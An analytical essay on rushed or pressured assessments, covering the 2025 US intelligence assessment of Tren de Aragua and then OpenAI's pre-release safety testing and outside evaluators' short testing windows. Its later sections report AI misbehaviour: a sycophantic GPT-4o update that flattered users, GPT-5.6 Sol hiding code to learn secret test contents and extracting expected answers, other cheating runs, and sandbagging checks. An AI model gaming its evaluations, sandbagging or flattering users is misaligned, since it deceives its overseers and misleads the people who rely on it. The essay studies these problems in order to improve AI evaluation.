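Joe Kent was acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, whose office (ODNI) oversees the council. On 24 March he sent the Times article to Michael Collins, the council's acting head, and others. He wrote that they needed to "rethink" the assessment, and he wanted a new one reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week. He conceded much of the factual point, calling the migration a hostile act "even if the gov of Venezuela isn't specifically tasking or enabling TDA's operations" (TDA is the gang).

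On 3 April Kent gave a different reason, writing that the draft needed some rewriting and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and President Trump. He asked for more on the shelter gang leaders had in Venezuela and on border policy under Joe Biden. "I understand some may view this as political, but it's not," he added. He wanted a version that ODNI could declassify and give to Miller's team. Over two days he and Collins exchanged proposed edits, and Collins accepted some of them.

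The public knows about these emails from people who described them to reporters, not from an official release. According to CSIS, an ODNI spokesperson called the story "false and fabricated" and described Kent as a patriot. Kent's defenders said he was trying to show more of what the agencies knew about the gang.

CSIS also considers an innocent explanation, that interviews with detained migrants had produced new information since February. New evidence would entitle officials to ask for another look. But the FBI dated the reporting behind its dissent to February 2024, a year before the first assessment, and Kent's 24 March email, as reported, appealed to common sense. One relevant piece of evidence did emerge in late March, when Chilean officials told the International Criminal Court that they suspected Venezuela's government of ordering a murder in Chile, which a group linked to the gang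 had carried out. Reader Supported News' *Spy Agencies Do Not Think Venezuela Directs Gang, Declassified Memo Shows* reports that the council mentioned this in its second assessment.

Kissinger had made a milder request in June 1969. He asked Helms to have an estimate rewritten with more evidence for the judgement that a new Soviet missile had not been shown to be able to guide its warheads to separate targets. Smith added the evidence but did not change the conclusion. Three members of the Board of National Estimates told the U.S. Senate committee that they saw nothing improper in asking for more evidence, but they took this request as an indirect attempt to change the judgement. In 2025, Kent went further by writing that the new text should protect the president and Gabbard. His request fits the definition of a ratifying assessment.

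### What the council wrote in April

The second assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, described Tren de Aragua (TDA) as a loose network of small cells that mostly committed low-skill crimes. The council thought this structure made it "highly unlikely" that the gang organised migration on a large scale. It wrote that the Maduro government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with TDA" and was not directing the gang's movement to the United States or its operations there. Fox News' *Tren de Aragua gang members are 'no different than ISIS'* quotes the council's reasons: Venezuelan police had treated the gang as a threat; the government's ties to other armed groups were an uneasy mix of cooperation and confrontation, without top-down orders; and such a decentralised gang would be hard to direct.

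The FBI's dissent was narrower than the president's claim. Its analysts agreed with the main judgement but believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies in several countries, including the United States. Their evidence came from migrants in custody, who could hope for lighter punishment in return for valuable information. Most of the other agencies did not find it credible that Venezuela's leaders were directing or enabling the gang's migration. These agencies had found no messages or payments to corroborate this, and would have expected to detect some if it were true.

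Later evidence has given the FBI's view some support. Rotella (2026), in *He’s Suspected of Hiring a Venezuelan Gang for a Political Killing*, reports that Chilean authorities accuse the Maduro government of hiring the gang to kidnap a dissident who had taken refuge in Chile. If they are right, powerful Venezuelans used the gang abroad at least once. That would not show that they directed its activities in the United States, but the FBI's analysts had not claimed that they did.

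Kent was reportedly happy with the final text and ordered its declassification, which helped make it public. ODNI released a redacted copy on 5 May after a freedom of information request, and it showed that the agencies still disagreed with the president.

### The dismissals and the administration's reply

By 14 May Gabbard had fired Collins and his deputy. Representative Castro (2025), in *Congressman Castro Statement on Director Gabbard's Firing of Top Two Officials*, said she fired them for telling the truth. ODNI instead accused the two of politicising intelligence themselves, a charge that CSIS calls "extremely difficult to believe" of officials with decades of service. In April, after The Washington Post reported on the assessment, an ODNI spokesperson had already blamed "deep state actors" for attacking successful policies, according to the Daily Herald. Gabbard said the leakers had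 "twisted and manipulated" the information to convey the opposite of its real finding.

The April text does not support Gabbard's account of the leak, because the newspapers had described its main judgement accurately. It also counts against the charge of bias, because officials trying to undermine the president would have had little reason to set out the best evidence for his side. The council had quoted the FBI's dissent, explained in half a page how analysts weighed the law enforcement sources, and listed developments that might change its judgement, such as Venezuela transferring weapons to the gang.

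An analytic ombudsman, inspectors general and two congressional committees have the power to examine what happened, but none appears to have published a finding on Kent's emails.

The courts have not settled the factual question either. A federal judge ordered a halt to the deportations on 15 March. The Supreme Court lifted that order on 7 April but required the government to give detainees notice and time to challenge their removal. In June the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), filed for the detainees, asked the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit to consider the April assessment. On 2 September a panel of three judges found that the detainees would probably win. But *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals* (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025) explains that the panel found that even the government's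 own facts did not amount to a war, invasion or predatory incursion, so it did not need to decide who controlled the gang.

The full court vacated the ruling later that month and dismissed the appeal on 13 August 2026. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the case was moot because the government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. Judge James Ho wrote separately that he would have upheld the proclamation because courts should defer to a president who declares an invasion. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck notes that, by every public indication, nobody has been removed under the Act since 15 March 2025, which he credits to the judges' insistence on notice and hearings. The agencies' findings embarrassed the administration but seem to have done little to stop the deportations.

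### Writing the next one

According to Carver, Helms withheld the Cambodia draft because events had made it useless, whereas Kent reopened the gang assessment because it was inconvenient. If Graham was right, the Cambodia draft was inconvenient too, and Helms withheld it before anyone at the White House could complain. Either way, Nixon's advisers did not get a formal paper. Trump's advisers had theirs more than two weeks before the proclamation, but it did not change what he signed.

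After the first Cambodia paper was withheld, the analysts still wrote another within months, at the State Department's request. The visible change was in Helms, who told his staff on 7 April that they owed policymakers a frank paper and then withheld two papers. John Huizenga, another member of the Board of National Estimates, testified that analysts who sense a hostile climate seldom tailor their work to please and more often "avoid the treatment of difficult issues".

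The 2025 dismissals gave analysts a stronger reason to avoid writing assessments. Collins had accepted some of Kent's edits and produced a text that Kent liked, but Collins still lost his post about five weeks later. Kent won Senate confirmation as head of the National Counterterrorism Center, according to ODNI's *Press Releases 2025* (2025). In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst, argues that a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances is teaching analysts that only silence protects their jobs. Her claim fits the incentives, but it would be hard to verify from outside, because nobody can count the assessments that analysts decided not to begin. Despite pressure from Kent, the council restated its main judgement two weeks after his first email. Its leaders lost their jobs only afterwards, so any effect of the dismissals would show in later papers.

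## GPT-4o: one week of tests before a fixed launch date

In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. The model handles text, images and sound. The staff faced no known demand for a particular finding, unlike the analysts who wrote about the Venezuelan gang. The Washington Post described the episode in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. It relied mainly on anonymous sources: three people familiar with the matter and a representative of the testing team. OpenAI published its own account of the tests in August, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

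### The date, the party and the fallback plan

The release was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, in a version that predates the 2025 one. Staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI promised to deploy only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

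| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, start work on early checkpoints |
| April | The testing team and company leaders agree on a fallback plan |
| Before the week of tests | OpenAI invites employees to a launch party |
| 8 May | Date on OpenAI's risk scorecard for the model |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, with text and image input and text output |
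| After the launch | METR and Apollo Research test the model |
| Late June | The red-teamers' access ends |
| July | The Post publishes its report |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

A party invitation is easy to withdraw, so the party is weak evidence that the launch could not be delayed. The launch date is better evidence, because the company's leaders set it before the testers had the final model. In the weeks before testing, the team held "dry runs" so that it could start "the moment we have the model", as its representative told the Post. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews test results, that it would have little time to study them. By the definitions used here, the assessment was late regardless of its quality.

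The representative had realised in April that time would be tight. He and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This sensible precaution made the tests more useful, because OpenAI could have acted on a bad result and still kept its launch date, with some loss of quality. The plan would have dealt with a fault that appeared late in training, but if the model's basic abilities had been dangerous, the earlier version would probably have shared most of them.

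### Was a week enough?

One of the Post's sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The article also reported that many employees were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought, although they expected the model to pass. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, complained of a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

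The testing team's representative said a week was enough to complete the evaluations. He admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it", and said the team had the full support of top executives. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She promised more time in future. OpenAI wrote in the system card that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked on the model from early March to late June.

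These statements are compatible because they describe different tests on different versions of the model. The red-teamers worked in four phases. Ten people began with early checkpoints that took in text and sound, then 30 tried versions with early safeguards, and 65 tested more advanced candidates. In the last phase, 65 people used the voice feature in the iPhone app. OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on risks that speech introduced, but the May launch did not include the new voice feature, so some of their work concerned a later release. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement, reports just over 70 outside experts, so some of the 100 may have joined afterwards.

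The catastrophic-risk tests were separate and mostly covered the model's text abilities. OpenAI says it ran them throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The single week the Post reported was probably this final sweep. So one group of testers could have had access for months while another had a week with the finished model. METR and Apollo Research became involved only after the text launch.

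That leaves the dispute over whether a week was enough. The results favour the representative, at least on this model:

- In hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.
- It failed all 100 trials of a test of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, although it completed some of the steps.
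- In text, it crossed OpenAI's threshold for medium persuasion risk only narrowly. Its political arguments beat those of professional writers in three comparisons out of twelve, and were no more persuasive overall.

None of these results came close to blocking the release. METR later found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4, and Apollo thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. Staff had good reason to expect this, because GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale and GPT-4o roughly matched it in English text and code. Their complaint about the process is still fair, because a week is much too short to investigate a model near a threshold, even if it might be enough to confirm that a model is far from dangerous.

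OpenAI gave the voice feature more time, and changed it after testing. Testers found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and added a classifier, a second program that stops the output if the voice changes. It also trained the model to refuse requests to identify a speaker, which raised the share of correct refusals from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one. At launch, OpenAI promised voice to some subscribers within weeks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, it then postponed the feature until the autumn for further safety tests. OpenAI had also cited technical infrastructure and usability as reasons for holding voice back, so safety may not explain the whole delay.

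### Testing an earlier version with a margin

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, did not think that rushed testing of the final model was necessarily a serious problem. He argued that a company can instead test a recent version if its tests have a large enough safety buffer. This means setting the warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level that the rest of training is unlikely to close the gap.

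Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the remaining training adds at most 10 percentage points. If the company sets its alarm threshold at 35%, any checkpoint that scores below it should finish training below 45%, which is still under the dangerous level of 50%. The testers can then take their time over the checkpoint, and rushed testing at the end matters less. GPT-4o's scores on autonomy and professional-level hacking suggest that this argument could have worked for it in those categories.

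The argument depends on knowing how much the last part of training can change a model. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, one participant said that an early version might realistically have had 80% of its initial training and only 70% of its post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model responds. The missing post-training could matter a good deal. Another participant accepted the argument in theory but preferred to test the final model, because direct observation requires less complicated reasoning.

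Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought OpenAI had not met its own framework. He noted that Anthropic's policy at the time relied on a buffer between tests, while OpenAI's relied on testing the final model before deployment. He argued that OpenAI could not use the buffer as a defense if it had promised to test the final model. He later conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and might have strongly implied, rather than required, a test of every final model. He also thought the point was mostly moot in this case, since OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o itself.

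His complaint about publication was firmer. OpenAI had promised a public scorecard showing the risk in each category, and had pledged to the White House in 2023 to publish its safety evaluations with each significant new release. At launch it said only that no category was above medium. Archived copies of the page show that OpenAI added a scorecard between 24 and 26 July. The scorecard was dated 8 May and at first gave only an overall rating. The August system card, published 87 days after the launch, gave the ratings by category and most of the other information he had wanted, though he thought it gave too little detail on the catastrophic-risk tests. Until then, outsiders had no scores to help them judge how wide the margin was.

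### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, about a year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A safety margin on dangerous abilities would not have helped with this problem, and tests of an earlier version would have missed it because it came from post-training.

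OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained how the update had made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

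Before launch, the company had several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence before launch | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no deployment test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off"; they worried about tone and style but did not name sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

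OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this research was yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. An expert who disliked the model's manner had no test score to cite, while the people in favour of launching had favourable data from real users. OpenAI launched because of that data, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

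The user data was also poor evidence on this question. OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the company had just trained the model partly on similar ratings. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well in such a trial, whether or not it was good for them. Only the experts were in a position to notice the problem, even if they couldn't say exactly what it was.

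Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline forced the company to release the update. It had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it could have delayed the release with little disruption. More testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to measure sycophancy or find out what was bothering the experts. But this is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected or who overruled them.

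OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the full update for roughly three days before the withdrawal began. OpenAI could withdraw it quickly because it ran the model on its own systems and had an older version ready, much as it had planned in 2024. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Restoring the old version could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and a quick withdrawal would be far less useful against a danger such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

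OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try certain updates early. It also said it would treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. This last promise most directly addresses what went wrong, because OpenAI would have to take testers' unease seriously before anyone could measure the problem.

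### What the lawsuits allege

The 2024 tests became a legal issue in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege in their complaint that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land, they allege that he moved the launch to 13 May, a day before Google was to present a rival model, and so cut months of planned evaluation to seven days. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to market. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing.

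Other families have made similar claims. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June 2026 over the death of a young woman, alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and repeats the claim that OpenAI squeezed months of tests into one week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same allegations.

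Both complaints quote the remark about the launch party from the Post's anonymous source, so they do not independently confirm the Post's reporting. Their claims that Altman overruled the safety team and that OpenAI had planned months of testing go further than the article. Those claims also fit poorly with the representative's statement that top executives fully supported his team, though he was speaking for the company and had his own work to defend.

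No court has yet settled these questions. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases in all. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge could be assigned.

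On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, accusing it among other things of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Private plaintiffs filed four further cases in San Francisco the same day, and their lawyers expect these to join the coordinated group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In late 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

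Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI rushed the tests, they may struggle to connect the rush to the deaths. The week of tests that the Post described covered catastrophic risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and running the same tests for longer would not have shown how the model treated a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. Red-teamers did look at self-harm. Early testers also sometimes spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and in the system card OpenAI called this language apparently benign and said it would study emotional reliance further. The plaintiffs' argument would be stronger if internal schedules showed that OpenAI had planned to test long, emotional conversations before launch but dropped those tests to meet the date.

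## How many days outside testers were given, 2024 to 2026

On 11 April 2025, a year after GPT-4o's rushed final tests, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers just days to assess new models, where it had once allowed months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

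OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a source who told a newspaper that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into that period, so a tester with a week would have missed them. In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and some testers had less than a week with it. A person who was testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

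The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two other complaints from the sources. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. It also gave testers checkpoints instead of the version it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

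OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the process and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no agreed standard for tests that involve extra training, and it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The point about automation is fair for fixed sets of questions, which a computer can run and mark overnight, but weaker for designing a new test or working out why a model failed an old one. The contrast between six months and a few days is also rough, because it compares OpenAI's whole testing period with the time individual testers received. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch but never said how long each of them had the model.

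### The windows on record

System cards and testers' reports sometimes give exact dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the compilation is not a final authority. In the table below, the figures for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the Claude models come from this compilation. The others come from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), its GPT-5.5 system card, and METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model.

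Two documents from 2025 include minimum testing times for comparison. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same minimum as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". The working-day counts below include all weekdays, even public holidays, and count the first and last days where the dates are known.

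| Model and launch | Tester | Disclosed window | Working days (share of 20) | End of window to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 (25%) | 3 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 5 (25%) | Not given |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | About 11, or 15 (55% or 75%) | Not given |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August | 17 (85%) | 6 days |
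| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo | Less than a week | At most 5 (25%) | Not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 (45%) | 5 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 (30%) | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | About 5 (25%) | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 (15%) | Not given |
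| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | About 5 (25%) | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 2 to 9 April | 6 (30%) | Not given |

METR had 15 days to test o3 according to OpenAI's system card, and three weeks according to METR's own report. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, though it doesn't say so in the card.

None of these windows reached 20 working days, though GPT-5's came closest. METR received its first checkpoint 20 working days before the launch but sent OpenAI preliminary results after 17. It is unclear whether its access continued until release. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that greater access and better methods had made this evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

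The time METR had to test OpenAI's main models grew from five working days in September 2024 to 17 in summer 2025, a few months after the Financial Times article, so the dates do not show tests getting steadily shorter. Testing periods from late 2025 onwards are shorter, but they mostly involve other testers and another developer, so they are weak evidence of a reversal.

Neither document existed when METR tested o1-preview, GPT-4.5 or o3, so they are an imperfect standard for those tests. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be an incremental improvement on GPT-5, so nine working days for that model may have been reasonable. Three days for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to defend, because another tester had concluded that it could not assess the model without new experiments.

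Where we know when a testing window closed, it closed three to six days before launch. That is enough time to adjust a filter, add a warning to the system card or postpone the launch, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again, so a developer faced with a serious finding would have had to choose between delay and a quick fix.

Many testing windows are missing from the public record, which may bias the table. OpenAI gives dates for SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 but does not say how many days the three other organisations whose dangerous-capability tests it describes had: CAISI, the UK institute and Irregular, a security company. Google said only that outside groups had an early 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because developers have a reason to publish long windows, while testers have a reason to mention short ones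 to explain limited results.

Testing can also take up only part of the time that testers have access to a model. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledged that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround".

### What a short window costs

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify testing periods of one to three weeks as short. In that time, testers can use public benchmarks, existing prompts and basic red-teaming to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, build software suited to the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons.

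Apollo Research ran into the first of these limits with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

Apollo's refusal was more informative than a hurried verdict would have been, because it made clear that Apollo was not vouching for the model. Other testers publish their results with a warning. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 before release, called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned against reading them as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. A system card that lists several outside testers can give readers more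 confidence in the model's safety than the testers intended.

Short testing periods also limit elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. METR found in September 2024 that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model it had already tested. But small changes to the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, had raised o1-preview's scores substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable, so METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities. METR reported a similar problem with o3 seven months later. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had used only simple scaffolds in "a relatively short time" and expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores.

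The UK institute tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. It set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. A test that stops at 10 million tokens could therefore make a capable model look much weaker than it is.

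Money and computing capacity limit outside testing as much as time does. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large test. More days would still let them run more of the test under the same cap.

Repetition matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. GPT-5.5 completed one of the UK institute's ranges, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for it. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

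| Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

A tester with time for only three attempts would probably conclude that the model could not complete the attack, but an attacker could keep trying. On the institute's expert-level tasks, which are narrower, GPT-5.5 succeeded 67% of the time on a single attempt and solved 90% of the tasks with five. Testers can run attempts in parallel, so a developer can partly make up for a short testing period by raising its usage limits.

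Sometimes testers have to repeat everything because the model has changed. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max records how this used up a window that was nine working days long on paper:

- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, and on 7 November another one.
- On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results, and that METR should ideally run the tests again.
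- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report.

METR collected everything in its published report after the warning, except for some results on the early checkpoint. It had two days between learning of the bug and sharing its draft, though it could have kept working until it published on 19 November. SecureBio had a milder version of the problem with GPT-5.5, where the checkpoints it tested differed slightly from the released model, so it planned to rerun its tests after launch.

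Testers also need time to read transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. A high score alone won't reveal whether the model cheated, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and disqualified those in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

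When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used another AI model to screen 385 runs for cheating. The screening model flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14. METR also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but only in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. It found no evidence, called the sample very limited and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future.

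Rushed testers can underestimate a model's capabilities by eliciting them poorly or allowing too few attempts, and can overestimate them by not reading transcripts. Underestimating is more dangerous for a release decision because it favours launching.

### When more time does not help

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 did not produce a reliable measurement, but a lack of time does not seem to have been the main reason. METR (2026) does not say how many days it was given. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and guidance on getting the best performance from the model. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about the key risks and told METR about incidents inside the company.

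METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

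| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Even with those tasks included, only five of the set's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Running the same tasks for another month would not have added longer ones, which METR would have had to write and calibrate well before it received the model.

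With more days, METR might have been able to reduce the cheating. It thought that the wording of the tasks and prompts influenced how often models cheated, so it could have reworded some instructions and rerun those tasks. Less cheating would make the scores more reliable, at least up to the length of the longest tasks.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is consistent with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which placed the model below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's judgment was reasonable but less independent than its own measurement would have been, because some of the evidence came from the company that wanted to release the model.

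The depth of access can matter more than its length. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Level | What testers get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access: they can question the model and read its outputs; minimal background information | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access: they can also see some internal data or train the model further; substantial information | A significant jump in abilities |
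| AL3 | White-box access: they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings; comprehensive information | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The proposal reserves the deepest access for certain cases, including tests that will help decide whether to release a model. The access METR describes for GPT-5.6 Sol was generous by the standards of 2024, but it fits the black-box category. Charnock and colleagues put access to raw reasoning and to versions without the usual safety training in that category because testers still see only what the model writes.

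Better access has already helped with a problem that more days could not solve. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily have been visible there. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read the models' reasoning, where a plan to sandbag is easier to spot. Grey-box access can also save time, because testers who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word need fewer repeated runs to get a precise estimate.

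But deeper access usually creates more work, and testers on a short schedule may not have time to read the extra documents. Deeper access also raises the risk that trade secrets or details of the safeguards will leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with controlled connections, confidentiality agreements or testing on company premises.

Longer windows also make it harder to choose between testing an early checkpoint and delaying the launch, because a model can change a lot in 20 working days. A company could avoid much of this conflict by giving testers regular access throughout training and doing a shorter check at the end. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants testing during training for another reason. In July 2026 he argued that release was no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal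 tests.

Testers do not always use more time when they have it. METR examined several DeepSeek and Qwen models after their release in 2025, so it had no launch date to meet, but it spent only about one working day on elicitation for each model. Its own staffing and priorities limited that work, and it warned that better scaffolds might exist.

### Access as a favour

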